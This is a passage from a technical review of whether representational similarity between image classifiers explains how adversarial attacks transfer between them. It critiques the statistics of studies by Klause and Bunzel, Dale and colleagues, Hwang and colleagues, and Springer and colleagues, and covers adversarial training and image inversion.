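If attacks transfer because networks share representations, pairs of networks with higher similarity scores should show more transfer. Two studies measured similarity and transfer over many pairs of image classifiers. One found no consistent relationship, and the other found a moderate correlation with the opposite sign to the one that would support its conclusion. However, neither study rules out other influences on transfer, so neither is strong evidence against shared representations.

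Even a well-controlled study might find only a weak relationship between similarity and transfer. Klabunde and colleagues warn that representational and behavioural measures can't generally be expected to correlate. The only inference they allow is that if two networks behave very differently, some representational measure should show a difference. That measure need not be CKA, which can miss the directions an attack uses.

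### Twenty networks and fourteen attacks

Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, compared 20 convolutional networks from the torchvision software library, ranging from AlexNet and SqueezeNet to DenseNet-201 and a large RegNet. For each pair, they calculated CKA between every layer of one network and every layer of the other, then averaged all the values. The scores had a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of only 0.05. The lowest was 0.32, between a VGG-11 and DenseNet-201, and the highest was 0.57, between SqueezeNet and MNASNet.

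Averaging removes most of the variation between individual pairs of layers, whose scores ran from 0.02 to 0.99 with a standard deviation of 0.20. Scores were highest in the early layers, lower in the middle and somewhat higher again near the output. Many of the pairs combine layers at very different depths, so even a network compared with itself would average below 1. The average also fell as the difference in the number of layers between the networks grew, so it partly reflects size.

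Klause and Bunzel therefore introduced a second score, Diagonal Box Similarity, which uses only layers at similar relative depths. Let $S_{ij}$ be the CKA between layer $i$ of one network and layer $j$ of the other. Draw a line from the first pair of layers to the last, put a box around each cell on the line that extends $r$ cells in every direction, and let $D$ be the set of all cells inside at least one box. The score is

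$$\mathrm{DBS} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(i,j)\in D} |S_{ij}|.$$

With $r = 5$, the scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.75, and networks of the same family, such as two VGGs, stood out more clearly.

The researchers then ran nine attack methods, five of them in both targeted and untargeted versions, for a total of 14 attacks. All of them work on the network's output, so none is a feature disruption attack. For each attack and each source model, they correlated the similarity scores with the success rates on the other 19 networks. No attack showed a consistent correlation across source models. There were signs of a correlation when the source was AlexNet, a VGG or a DenseNet, but none when it was a ResNet or RegNet. Diagonal Box Similarity gave more extreme correlations in some cases but lower ones on average.

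Klause and Bunzel used the absolute value of each correlation, so negative relationships counted as much as positive ones. With 19 points, two unrelated quantities have an average absolute correlation of about 0.19 by chance. Some of the measured correlations exceeded 0.8, but the heatmaps showed no corresponding pattern. For example, the success rates of attacks from AlexNet differed by only 7 percentage points across the target models. Size alone could produce a correlation here. AlexNet is small, so its similarity to another network tends to fall as the other network gets deeper, and the success rates also varied with depth.

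### What the success rates measure

Klause and Bunzel don't define "success", name the dataset, or give the perturbation budget. These omissions matter because their figures are strange. The table gives the average percentage for transferred attacks.

| Attack | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Projected Gradient Descent | 46 | 75 |
| Fast Gradient Sign Method | 64 | 83 |
| Auto Conjugate Gradient | 89 | 89 |
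| Carlini-Wagner L0 | 92 | 93 |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | 93 | 93 |
| DeepFool | 92 | – |
| Spatial Transformation | 94 | – |
| Square Attack | – | 94 |
| Boundary Attack | – | 94 |

Attacks succeeded 87% of the time on their source model, so most of these attacks appear to work better on networks they were not built for. The Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool and Boundary attacks have some of the highest transfer rates, although they search for the smallest change that fools the source model. Such a change leaves the image barely across that model's decision boundary, so it should transfer badly. The targeted version of Projected Gradient Descent also has a higher rate than the untargeted one, although producing a chosen class is harder than producing any error. The text also gives a range of 75 to 92% across networks for the untargeted version, which is impossible if the average is 46%.

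These patterns would make sense if the figures for transferred attacks were the percentage of images that the target model still classified correctly. The smallest perturbations would then leave accuracy highest, and untargeted Projected Gradient Descent would lower it the most. The averages by target model also fit this reading, since they are lowest for SqueezeNet (68%) and AlexNet (71%), the least accurate classifiers in the set, and highest for the large RegNet (87%), the most accurate. But the 87% figure for direct attacks doesn't fit, because an attack that left its own source model 87% accurate would have failed.

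If the figures for transferred attacks record remaining accuracy, Klause and Bunzel's conclusion that complex networks are more vulnerable to these attacks is backwards. Their failure to find a consistent correlation is less affected, since reversing the scale doesn't change a correlation's absolute value.

### Why a decision tree predicted the rates so closely

The same study also has an apparently strong positive result. Klause and Bunzel trained decision trees, which predict a number through a series of yes-or-no tests on the inputs. The inputs were the similarity score for a pair of networks and the number of layers in each. They trained the trees on a random 80% of the data and tested them on the rest. The table compares each tree's squared error with the error from always guessing the average, and gives the share of predictions within one percentage point of the true rate.

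| Attacks | Reduction in squared error | Predictions within one point |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box, targeted | 99% | 96% |
| Black-box, untargeted | 95% | 74% |
| Carlini-Wagner, targeted | 98% | 91% |
| Carlini-Wagner, untargeted | 94% | 71% |
| All targeted | −2% | 8% |
| All untargeted | −25% | 4% |

Klause and Bunzel conclude that similarity scores can predict the transfer of Carlini-Wagner attacks and of black-box attacks, which use only a model's outputs, not its gradients.

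Those attacks had success rates with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so predicting them to within one point is much easier than it sounds. But low variation doesn't fully explain the result, because trees trained on all the attacks with low variation came within one point only about a third of the time. The most successful trees must have used information that distinguishes one pair from another.

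The layer counts probably let a tree identify which networks were in the pair. Twenty networks of different designs mostly have different numbers of layers, so a tree can learn the usual success rate for each target model and predict that. With a random split, nearly every network in the test data also appears in the training data, usually many times. The tree could then predict well even if the similarity score were useless. Klause and Bunzel don't report a tree trained on layer counts alone, or a test on networks absent from training. Either would show how much the similarity score contributes.

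The targeted black-box group also contains duplicates. Its two attacks, Square and Boundary, have the same average success rate, so every pair of networks appears twice with identical inputs. A random split therefore puts the duplicates of about 80% of the test cases into the training data. The untargeted black-box group contains only Spatial Transformation, so it has no duplicates, and 74% of its predictions are close, compared with 96% for the targeted group. Duplicates may explain some of that gap, but a tree that identifies the target model could reach a high score without them.

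The method failed where success rates varied most, which is where similarity has the most to explain. For Projected Gradient Descent and the Fast Gradient Sign Method together, the trees did worse than guessing the average success rate. In the groups where the trees did well, Klause and Bunzel looked for a visible link between similarity and success rate but found none. For instance, SqueezeNet was most similar to MNASNet, but that pair had one of the lowest success rates.

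#### Choosing source models by CKA

Cox and Bunzel (2025) build on the positive result in a follow-up, *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, which proposes a procedure for organizations that must estimate how vulnerable a model is before releasing it. Testing attacks from every possible source model is infeasible, so they recommend using at least one source with high CKA to the model and at least one with low CKA. They suggest thresholds of about 0.55 and 0.35 for CKA, or 0.70 and 0.45 for Diagonal Box Similarity. They add no new experiment and cite the earlier study as showing that CKA helps estimate black-box success rates.

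The thresholds are also hard to meet because they lie two standard deviations from the average in the earlier study. If the scores roughly follow a normal distribution, only about four of the 190 pairs of networks would fall beyond each threshold, and most of the 20 networks would have no source model in one or both groups. The thresholds may not apply to other images either, since *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* reports that the similarity of two vision models can change with the dataset. Using a varied set of source models is still sensible, whether or not CKA predicts transfer.

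### A correlation with the wrong sign

*Towards Predicting the Success of Transfer-based Attacks by Quantifying Shared Feature Representations* (Dale, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) compared only the final feature vectors, the activations just before the classifier. The researchers used five networks trained on ImageNet: ResNet-50, MobileNetV3, EfficientNet-B0, Inception-v3 and Inception-ResNet-v2. The inputs came from three other datasets: Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing), RESISC45 (aerial photographs) and SI-Score (ImageNet objects placed on various backgrounds). For each dataset, the researchers trained a new classifier on top of each frozen network. They then attacked with the Fast Gradient Sign Method, which takes a single step along the sign of the gradient, and changed each pixel value by at most 8/255.

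To compare two networks, they used UMAP, an algorithm that arranges points on a plane so that close neighbours stay close. They fitted the arrangement to the source model's vectors and then placed the target model's vectors on the same plane. If $P$ and $Q$ are the two sets of points, the Hausdorff distance between them is

$$H(P,Q) = \max\Big\{\max_{p\in P}\min_{q\in Q}\|p-q\|,\ \max_{q\in Q}\min_{p\in P}\|p-q\|\Big\}.$$

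This distance is the furthest that any point in one set lies from the nearest point in the other. The researchers scaled it so that 0 means the sets coincide and 1 means they overlap least. One stray point can decide the result, and Dale and colleagues acknowledge that the distance is too sensitive to outliers.

A deeper problem is that this method compares the two networks' units by position, padding the shorter vector with zeros. Two networks with identical units in a different order could therefore appear far apart, as with untranslated activation perturbations. The researchers did train five copies of a VGG-19 from scratch and found that they kept a similar overall structure on the plane. That is reassuring for copies of one architecture, but the main study compares different architectures. The evidence is also a set of plots.

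The correlation between the distance and the target model's accuracy after the attack was −0.56. Lower accuracy means a more successful attack, as Dale and colleagues state in their methods, so attacks worked better between networks that were further apart. Dale and colleagues instead interpret the correlation as moderate evidence that attacks succeed more between similar networks.

Even that reversed relationship comes mostly from differences between the datasets. The researchers published the figures for every pair, which makes it possible to calculate the correlation separately for each dataset:

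| Dataset | Pairs with a distance | Average distance | Average accuracy after attack | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 20 | 0.69 | 37% | −0.14 |
| RESISC45 | 16 | 0.46 | 72% | +0.04 |
| SI-Score | 17 | 0.27 | 93% | +0.39 |
| All three | 53 | 0.49 | 65% | −0.57 |

Distances are larger and accuracy is lower on Fashion-MNIST than on SI-Score, so pooling the two datasets creates a strong trend that exists within neither. Only SI-Score has a noticeable correlation (0.39) in the direction that the shared-features explanation predicts, and 17 overlapping pairs are too few to distinguish it from chance.

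The individual Fashion-MNIST results are no better evidence that similarity predicts transfer. The two Inception networks fell to between 6 and 10% accuracy whichever network was the source, so similarity could have made little difference. MobileNetV3 kept 79% accuracy against attacks from the ResNet-50, its closest match at a distance of 0.12, but only 19 to 23% against attacks from the three more distant source models.

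### Transfer as a similarity score

Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, took a different approach and used transfer itself to define how similar two networks are. Let $X$ be the images that networks $A$ and $B$ both classify correctly, and let $x_A$ and $x_B$ be versions of image $x$ attacked using $A$ and $B$ respectively. Their score, Similarity by Attack Transferability, is

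$$\mathrm{SAT}(A,B) = \log \max\Big\{c,\ \frac{100}{2|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\big(\mathbf{1}[A(x_B)\neq y] + \mathbf{1}[B(x_A)\neq y]\big)\Big\}.$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is a small constant that prevents taking the logarithm of zero. The score is the logarithm of the percentage of successful transfers, averaged over both directions. Its maximum is $\log 100 \approx 4.6$.

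They applied it to 69 ImageNet networks, including convolutional networks, transformers and mixtures of the two. All had an accuracy between 79 and 83%, which limits the effect of differences in accuracy. The attack was Projected Gradient Descent with 50 steps and a budget of 8/255, on 5,000 images. The average score was 2.73, equivalent to a transfer rate of about 15%. Networks with the same architecture scored higher:

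| What differs between the networks | ResNet-50 | ViT-S (a transformer) |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 4.23 (about 69%) | 4.21 (about 67%) |
| Training settings such as learning rate | 4.05 (about 57%) | 4.22 (about 68%) |
| Training method, such as augmentation or type of supervision | 3.27 (about 26%) | 3.44 (about 31%) |

To find out which design choices matter, Hwang and colleagues described each network by 13 components and trained a regression model to predict a pair's score from the components that differed. They then scrambled one component at a time and measured how much the predictions changed. The base architecture mattered most, and the design of the input layer mattered about as much as basic components such as normalization and activation functions. A clustering algorithm, which the researchers set to produce ten clusters, also grouped the networks largely by these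 properties. For example, one cluster consisted mostly of ResNets and their relatives whose first layer is a 7-by-7 convolution, while another contained mainly transformers that split the image into 16-by-16-pixel patches.

The importance of the input layer could mean that networks that read pixels differently learn different features, or that they learn similar features but are sensitive to different pixel patterns. Some of the effect may also come from resizing. Hwang and colleagues resized the attacked image when two networks needed different image sizes, and *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) found that resizing alone can greatly reduce transfer.

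*BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark of attacks, concludes that architectural similarity doesn't reliably predict transfer. This seems to conflict with the result over 69 networks, but architectural similarity can matter on average and still predict transfer poorly for a particular pair.

#### Why this score can't test the explanation

Similarity by Attack Transferability is a transfer rate on a logarithmic scale, so two networks with a high score have high transfer by definition. The score therefore can't provide independent evidence that similar networks share weaknesses. Testing whether similarity causes transfer requires a measure of similarity that involves no attack, such as CKA. The score could then serve as the outcome to predict. *BlackboxBench* has the same circularity in its Adversarial Divergence measure, which compares the distributions of perturbations that attacks on two networks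 produce. This measure tracks transfer closely, but it describes the attacks rather than the networks' layers.

The score is also ambiguous in the same ways as a transfer rate. Two fragile networks can score highly without having much in common, and averaging the two directions hides any asymmetry. In a CIFAR-10 test, Hwang and colleagues compared a fully trained network with one at epoch 0, the start of training, and obtained 2.84, which is above the average of 2.73 for the 69 ImageNet networks. The datasets are too different for a direct comparison, but without a baseline, a score of 2.73 isn't evidence of substantial shared learning.

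Hwang and colleagues say there is no ground truth for similarity between architectures, so they instead tested whether their similarity score is useful. They averaged the outputs of the two networks in each of the 2,346 possible pairs. Averaging reduced the error more when the networks were less similar, with a correlation of −0.32 between the score and the reduction. This suggests that networks with little transfer between them also tend to make different mistakes on ordinary images. Those mistakes could differ for many reasons, so the result doesn't show whether the networks' layers match.

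### What else affects the transfer rate

One confounder is the target model's fragility, which varies between images as well as between networks. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) attacked a single VGG-16, trained on photographs of faces, using different attack methods and source models with different architectures and training data. Attacked images tended to transfer better when the target model had a larger gradient on them, regardless of how they were made.

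Some networks are also better sources than others. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* tested 18 ImageNet networks in all 306 ordered pairs and found that attacks from VGG-16 and VGG-19 transferred best, in both targeted and untargeted tests. Attacks from VGG-16 transferred well to Inception-v2, but attacks from Inception-v2 did much worse on VGG. A symmetric score such as CKA can't explain this difference. How good a source is also depends on the attack, since VGG-19 was the worst of the three source models in the 2020 layer sweep. One reason sources differ is how smoothly the loss changes around an image. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment* (2023) found that training a source model to agree with another model also flattened its loss surface, which itself tends to help transfer, so similarity and smoothness can rise together.

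Transfer also depends on the strength of the attack. The results of *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) suggested that methods better at fooling the source model transferred less well. An iterative attack fooled the source more than 99% of the time, while a single-step attack fooled it least often. Studies also differ in which attacks they count. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* included attacks that had failed on the source model, so its results reflect both the attack's strength and its ability to transfer.

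Ceiling effects arise when nearly every attack succeeds. If the success rate is about 94% for every pair, as it apparently was for several attacks in Klause and Bunzel's study, even a large difference in similarity can produce only a small difference in transfer. The two Inception networks show the same problem at the other end of the accuracy scale. Possible remedies are to choose an attack budget that gives intermediate rates or to analyse the odds of success instead of the percentage. A rise from 94 to 97% doubles the odds, while a rise from 50 to 53% increases them by only 13%.

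Finally, pairs of networks are not independent. Twenty networks make 380 ordered pairs, but each network appears in 38 of them, so one unusual network can create a trend. The effective sample size is closer to the number of networks, which is often small. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) tested whether more robust source networks gave better transfer, using ten CIFAR-10 networks as sources. The correlations ranged from −0.5 to 0.5 across nine attacks, and the study concluded that robustness was not a significant factor. But with ten networks, a correlation must exceed about 0.63 in magnitude to be significant at the 5% level, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

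### How to isolate the effect of similarity

Four networks are enough to show the basic idea. Suppose source 1 resembles target A more than target B, and source 2 resembles B more than A. Let $T_{1A}$ be the transfer from source 1 to target A, and so on, and calculate

$$(T_{1A} - T_{1B}) - (T_{2A} - T_{2B}).$$

If target A is more fragile against both sources, both brackets rise by the same amount and the increase cancels. If source 1 is better against both targets, both terms in the first bracket rise, and that increase cancels too. The result therefore measures whether each source does especially well on the target it resembles. If the shared-representations explanation is right, the result should be positive.

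With more networks, a regression does the same job:

$$T_{st} = \mu + \alpha_s + \tau_t + \beta S_{st} + e_{st}.$$

Here $T_{st}$ is the log-odds of transfer from source $s$ to target $t$, $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_s$ is the quality of the source, $\tau_t$ is the fragility of the target, $S_{st}$ is their measured similarity and $e_{st}$ is the remaining error. The coefficient $\beta$ shows whether similarity helps predict transfer beyond source quality and target fragility. To judge its size, one can compare it with the values obtained by repeatedly shuffling the networks' names in the similarity table, moving each row together with its column. This preserves the dependence between pairs that share a network. A prediction method should also be tested on networks that were completely absent from its training data.

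Dale and colleagues' Fashion-MNIST figures allow a simple version of this analysis, using accuracy instead of log-odds. The correlation between the distances and the accuracies is −0.48 after subtracting the effects of source and target from both. Attacks still did better between more distant networks, largely because of the surprising result for the ResNet-50 and MobileNetV3. Five networks are far too few to establish a reversed effect, but the figures don't support the original conclusion even after controlling for source and target.

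Demontis and colleagues corrected for fragility in another way, dividing the target model's error under a transferred attack by its error under a direct attack. They trained source and target models on separate sets of handwritten 8s and 9s and measured the cosine between the gradients of the two models' losses. This cosine had a statistically significant correlation with the error ratio, so one kind of similarity does predict transfer after a correction for fragility. But the cosine measures similarity in how the models respond to small changes, and it is already part of the first-order formula for transfer. This kind of similarity doesn't require any two layers to match.

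The choice of transfer measure also matters. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) uses targeted transfer to avoid a bias in untargeted tests. For untargeted attacks, a researcher can count how often two models choose the same wrong class on the images both get wrong, as *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* did. Similarity and transfer should be measured on the same images, and on several samples of them. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* argues that the transfer rate between the same two models can vary vastly with the choice of test images.

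Neither correlation study used a feature disruption attack or compared similarity at the layer under attack. A study that did both could run a sharper test within each pair of networks. If shared representations cause transfer, similarity at a given layer should predict the transfer of attacks on that layer better than the transfer of attacks on other layers. Testing within a pair would hold the target model's fragility and both architectures constant. Measures other than CKA would also work. For example, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) uses nearest-neighbour overlap for a related question about language models. The test would still need to control for depth, because attacks on some layers transfer better to every target model.

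Architecture is the hardest confounder to remove when comparing pairs of networks. Two ResNets may have both similar layers and similar weaknesses because they share a design, without the similar layers causing the weaknesses. Comparing only networks of one architecture helps, but their similarity may then vary too little for a correlation to show. The alternative is to change the similarity deliberately and measure how transfer changes.

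## Whether adversarial training makes networks share more features

Adversarial training changes which features a network learns while leaving its architecture and task the same. At each training step, the researcher attacks the current network and trains it on the attacked images:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big].$$

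Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $\varepsilon$ limits the length of the training perturbations, so $\varepsilon = 0$ is ordinary training. A larger $\varepsilon$ forces the network to stop relying on non-robust features, which are useful patterns that a small perturbation can reverse. If all networks are left with much the same features, robust models should resemble one another more than ordinary models do. Attacks transfer better from slightly robust models, but shared features are only one possible reason.

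### Slightly robust source models

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, used ResNet-50 as the source architecture throughout and varied only its robustness, with ten values of $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 5. They took 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one from each class, and randomly assigned each a different intended class. The attack ran for 300 steps with a budget of 16/255, using momentum, random image transformations and a loss designed to raise the intended class's raw score. The table gives the percentage of images that each target model assigned to the intended class.

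| Target model | $\varepsilon = 0$ | $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | $\varepsilon = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9 | 84.0 | 67.0 |
| VGG-16 | 40.0 | 78.8 | 62.4 |
| Inception-v3 | 43.6 | 73.1 | 55.0 |
| ResNet-50v2 | 15.3 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 39.6 | 68.9 | 53.6 |
| ViT (a transformer) | 3.9 | 33.4 | 36.0 |
| CLIP | 0.4 | 11.2 | 26.7 |

CLIP is a transformer trained to match images with captions, not to predict ImageNet labels. It classifies a photograph by finding the class name whose encoding is closest to the image's.

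A perturbation of length 0.1, spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, changes each value by about a fifteenth of one step on the scale from 0 to 255, whereas the attack can change each value by up to 16 steps. Yet a robustness of 0.1 more than quadrupled the attack's success rate on ResNet-50v2 and raised it more than eightfold on ViT.

Springer and colleagues' attack used only the output layer, yet it reached 84.0% on DenseNet-121 from the slightly robust source and 77.9% from the ordinary one. The best Feature Distribution Attack from an ordinary ResNet-50 reached 57.9%. Much of the difference between 84.0% and 57.9% therefore comes from better optimization.

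Springer and colleagues conclude that slightly robust networks share features with every ordinary network they tested, even though ordinary networks may not share many with one another. An attack's success rate alone can't establish this, because the attack could produce the intended class by changing only a few especially vulnerable features. So they ran a second experiment on the features themselves.

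### Copying a representation

The second attack works on the penultimate layer, the last one before the classifier. The attacker chooses a reference image $r$ and a starting image $x$ from another class, and perturbs $x$ until the source model represents it as much like $r$ as possible:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 16/255}\ \|h_s(x+\delta) - h_s(r)\|_2.$$

Springer and colleagues paired each of 990 starting images with each of ten reference images, for 9,900 attacks per source model. They gave the altered image and the reference image to a target model and measured the cosine between its representations of the two. Both vectors come from the same network, so it doesn't matter that the source and target models use different coordinates. The table gives average cosines.

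| Target model | $\varepsilon = 0$ | $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | $\varepsilon = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| VGG-16 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| ViT | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| CLIP | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.57 |

Every target model's features moved closer to the reference when the source was slightly robust. The size of the cosine is harder to interpret, since two unrelated photographs can have a fairly high cosine if all of a network's representations share a large common component. That is probably true of CLIP, whose cosine was 0.53 even for a source that produced the intended class only 0.4% of the time. Cosines can therefore be compared safely only within a row. ViT's cosine clearly rose, from 0.07 to about 0.2, but that is hardly the substantial overlap that Springer and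 colleagues infer.

A repeat of the experiment on CIFAR-10 showed a smaller effect. The cosine for VGG-16 rose only from 0.74 to 0.75 before declining. For ViT, it rose from 0.27 to 0.38, then dropped to 0.13 at $\varepsilon = 1$.

### A smoother source model

Slight robustness could also help by making it easier to build a good attack on the source model. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, measured how sharply the loss curves around an image, using the largest eigenvalue $\sigma$ of the loss's matrix of second derivatives with respect to the pixels. When $\sigma$ is large, the gradient changes quickly as the image changes, so a perturbation built from that gradient tends to work only on that network.

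Adversarial training reduces this curvature. If the loss on a training image is already at a local minimum, its gradient there is zero, and the worst perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ raises the loss by about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma\,\varepsilon^2.$$

Training against such perturbations penalizes this rise and therefore $\sigma$. In Zhang and colleagues' networks, curvature fell steeply at small $\varepsilon$ and then levelled off, while the cosine between the source and target models' gradients fell gradually over the whole range. They suggest that transfer first improves because the models quickly become smoother, and later declines because smoothness can increase little further while the gradients continue to diverge.

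The cosine between the gradients falls even at the small values of $\varepsilon$ where transfer improves. This is a serious problem for the shared-features explanation, because the cosine is the only factor in the first-order formula for transfer that measures similarity. A defender could reply that the gradient at the original image is a poor guide to where a 300-step attack ends up, especially in a network whose loss curves sharply, but the improvement would then still depend on curvature.

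Other training methods improve transfer without using attacked images. Zhang and colleagues tested targeted attacks from ResNet-18s on a ResNet-50, using CIFAR-10 and a perturbation budget of 8/255. The attacks succeeded 39% of the time with ordinary source networks and 61% with adversarially trained ones. Success reached 75% both when they instead penalized the sensitivity of the source's outputs to its input pixels and when they used sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for weights around which the loss is flat. They found that the sensitivity penalty mainly improved smoothness, while sharpness-aware minimization mainly kept gradients similar, so similarity matters for transfer, but adversarial training did not increase it.

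Smoothness could also explain the results for the penultimate layer, since that attack also follows the source model's gradients. A better source model should help against every target in much the same way, and success peaked at about $\varepsilon = 0.1$ for all the convolutional targets. But the transformers' features moved most when the source's $\varepsilon$ was between 0.5 and 1, so the best source depends partly on the target.

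#### Why very robust sources do worse

Springer and colleagues suggest that a very robust source network no longer responds to many of the non-robust features that ordinary networks use, so an attack built on it leaves those features unchanged. Cianfarani and colleagues found a similar drop in attack transfer among CIFAR-10 networks of three widths. Attacks built on ordinary networks reduced other ordinary networks to 2 to 15% accuracy, while attacks built on robust networks left ordinary networks at 59 to 79%.

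They attribute the poor transfer to differences in representation. When they ran the attacked images through both networks, linear CKA between a robust source and an ordinary target fell sharply right after the first layer, whereas it stayed high in the early layers for two networks trained the same way. Even on unaltered images, robust and ordinary networks of the same design had very low CKA.

However, their attacks on robust networks often failed even against the source network, leaving it 38 to 43% accurate, whereas the accuracy of ordinary networks fell to zero. Weak attacks may therefore explain some of the poor transfer, but they can't explain all of it, because attacks made on robust sources worked better against other robust networks than attacks made on ordinary sources. Springer and colleagues likewise found that success against networks trained at $\varepsilon = 3$ rose substantially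 as the source became more robust. The best source therefore depends on how robust the target is, as one would expect if robust and ordinary networks rely on partly different features.

### Image inversion and shared invariance

A transfer attack tests whether changes that strongly affect one network also affect another. Image inversion, which Athanasiadis and colleagues used in their stitching experiments, makes the complementary test possible, of whether changes that hardly affect one network hardly affect another. The researcher changes noise or an unrelated photograph until a chosen layer responds almost exactly as it does to a reference image:

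$$\min_{x'}\ \frac{\|h_s(x') - h_s(r)\|_2}{\|h_s(r)\|_2}.$$

This is nearly the same objective as in the attack on the penultimate layer, but without a limit on the change.

Suppose a layer in network A computes $u$ and $v$, and a layer in network B computes only $u$. An image inverted through A preserves $u$ and $v$ from the reference image, so B's activations also stay the same. But an attack on A might change only $v$, which would not affect B. In the other direction, an attack on B changes $u$ and so disturbs both networks. An image inverted through B preserves $u$ but leaves $v$ arbitrary, so A represents it differently from the reference image. Each test can therefore detect a difference that the other misses, but neither shows whether individual units match.

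Inversion can also test the effect of slight robustness without an attack budget. In the earlier paper *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) inverted CIFAR-10 test images through ResNet-50s of varying robustness and measured how often an ordinary ResNet-50 classified the inverted images as the reference image's class. The rate was 58% for images from an ordinary network, 80% for images from a network trained at $\varepsilon = 1/16$ and 56% for $\varepsilon = 1$. The decline at high robustness therefore doesn't depend on a tight pixel budget. A robust network trained at $\varepsilon = 1/2$ identified only 9.9% of the images from the ordinary network, no better than chance.

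The same paper suggests that the overlap occurs because many non-robust features respond to small parts of larger, robust patterns, such as the whiskers of a cat. An attack that has to change the whole pattern would then also change its parts, including the different parts used by different ordinary networks.

Springer and colleagues tested whether robust and non-robust features are related. They trained networks on perturbed images labelled so that non-robust features indicated the assigned class and robust features pointed away from it. They then tested the networks on images inverted through robust models, in which only robust features should have been informative. If the two kinds of features were unrelated, accuracy should have been below chance. It was 11 to 14% on CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, and 22 to 24% on a set of nine ImageNet classes, where chance is 11%. These results support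 a relationship between the two kinds of features, although the CIFAR-10 effect is small.

#### A score for shared invariance

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, turned inversion into a similarity score. Let $X$ be a set of images and $X'$ their inverted versions, made from random noise through the source model $s$. The score is the linear CKA between the target model's representations of the two sets, averaged over several choices of $X'$:

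$$\mathrm{STIR}(t \mid s) = \mathrm{CKA}\big(h_t(X),\, h_t(X')\big), \qquad h_s(X') \approx h_s(X).$$

The score compares the target model with itself and depends on which network made the inverted images, so swapping the two networks can change the score. Nanda and colleagues applied it to the penultimate layers of ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10.

| Pair of networks | CKA between them on ordinary images | Shared invariance in the two directions |
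|---|---|---|
| Both ordinary | 0.97 | 0.61 and 0.56 |
| Both robust | 0.94 | 0.93 and 0.94 |
| Robust and ordinary | 0.54 | 0.51 with images from the robust network, 0.41 with images from the ordinary one |

CKA on ordinary images was slightly higher for the two ordinary networks than for the two robust ones, but shared invariance was far higher for the robust pair. The robust networks also gave the same class to about 90% of the inverted images, compared with 35 to 52% for the ordinary networks.

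Nanda and colleagues found that shared invariance declined with depth in ordinary networks but remained high throughout robust ones. Adversarial training also raised shared invariance between ResNets and VGGs, and between a network trained on CIFAR-10 and one trained on CIFAR-100, so the effect isn't limited to copies of one network.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, also made inverted images from noise and showed them to people. People could hardly recognize the images made from late layers of ten ordinary vision networks, although the networks used to make them still classified them correctly. How well people recognized a network's images correlated closely with how well other networks recognized them. Much of what an ordinary network ignores in an image therefore seems specific to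 that network.

### The modified universality hypothesis

In *If You've Trained One You've Trained Them All*, Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022) used inversion to compare networks of different architectures. They argue that ordinary similarity scores are too high because some features, like the fur texture and dogs' bodies described earlier, occur together in photographs. In *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity*, Jones (2022) explains how inversion separates such features. Suppose a network detects cats' tails but not their ears. If a researcher starts from a picture of a toucan and inverts a picture of a cat through this network, the toucan gains a cat's tail but not a cat's ears, so an ear detector in another network doesn't respond.

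Across nine ImageNet architectures, the average CKA was 0.67 on ordinary images and much lower on inverted ones. As networks became more robust, their similarity on inverted images increased, whatever their architecture. Jones and colleagues proposed that networks converge on similar features when training constrains them enough, as adversarial training does. This idea became known as the modified universality hypothesis. If it is right, studying one robust network could reveal the workings of many others.

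Jones's group calculated CKA between two different networks on the inverted images. Jones describes this measure as the same as Nanda and colleagues', but unlike theirs, it also falls when the networks scale the same features differently. In the earlier example of two networks that compute the same function from the same ten features, Nanda and colleagues' shared-invariance score would be 1, while CKA between the networks would be 0.34.

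#### The re-test

In October 2025, Klabunde and colleagues re-tested the hypothesis with four measures: linear CKA, Procrustes similarity, nearest-neighbour overlap and a measure that compares the representations' topology. They used seven convolutional architectures on ImageNet-1k (the usual 1,000 classes), seven on CIFAR-10 and four on ImageNet-100 (a 100-class subset). They compared penultimate layers only between networks with the same $\varepsilon$, which went up to 3 on ImageNet and 1 on CIFAR-10.

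| Dataset | Ordinary images | Inverted images |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | similarity rose with robustness on all four measures | similarity rose |
| ImageNet-100 | only nearest-neighbour overlap showed a significant trend | similarity rose |
| CIFAR-10 | only nearest-neighbour overlap showed a significant trend | similarity rose |

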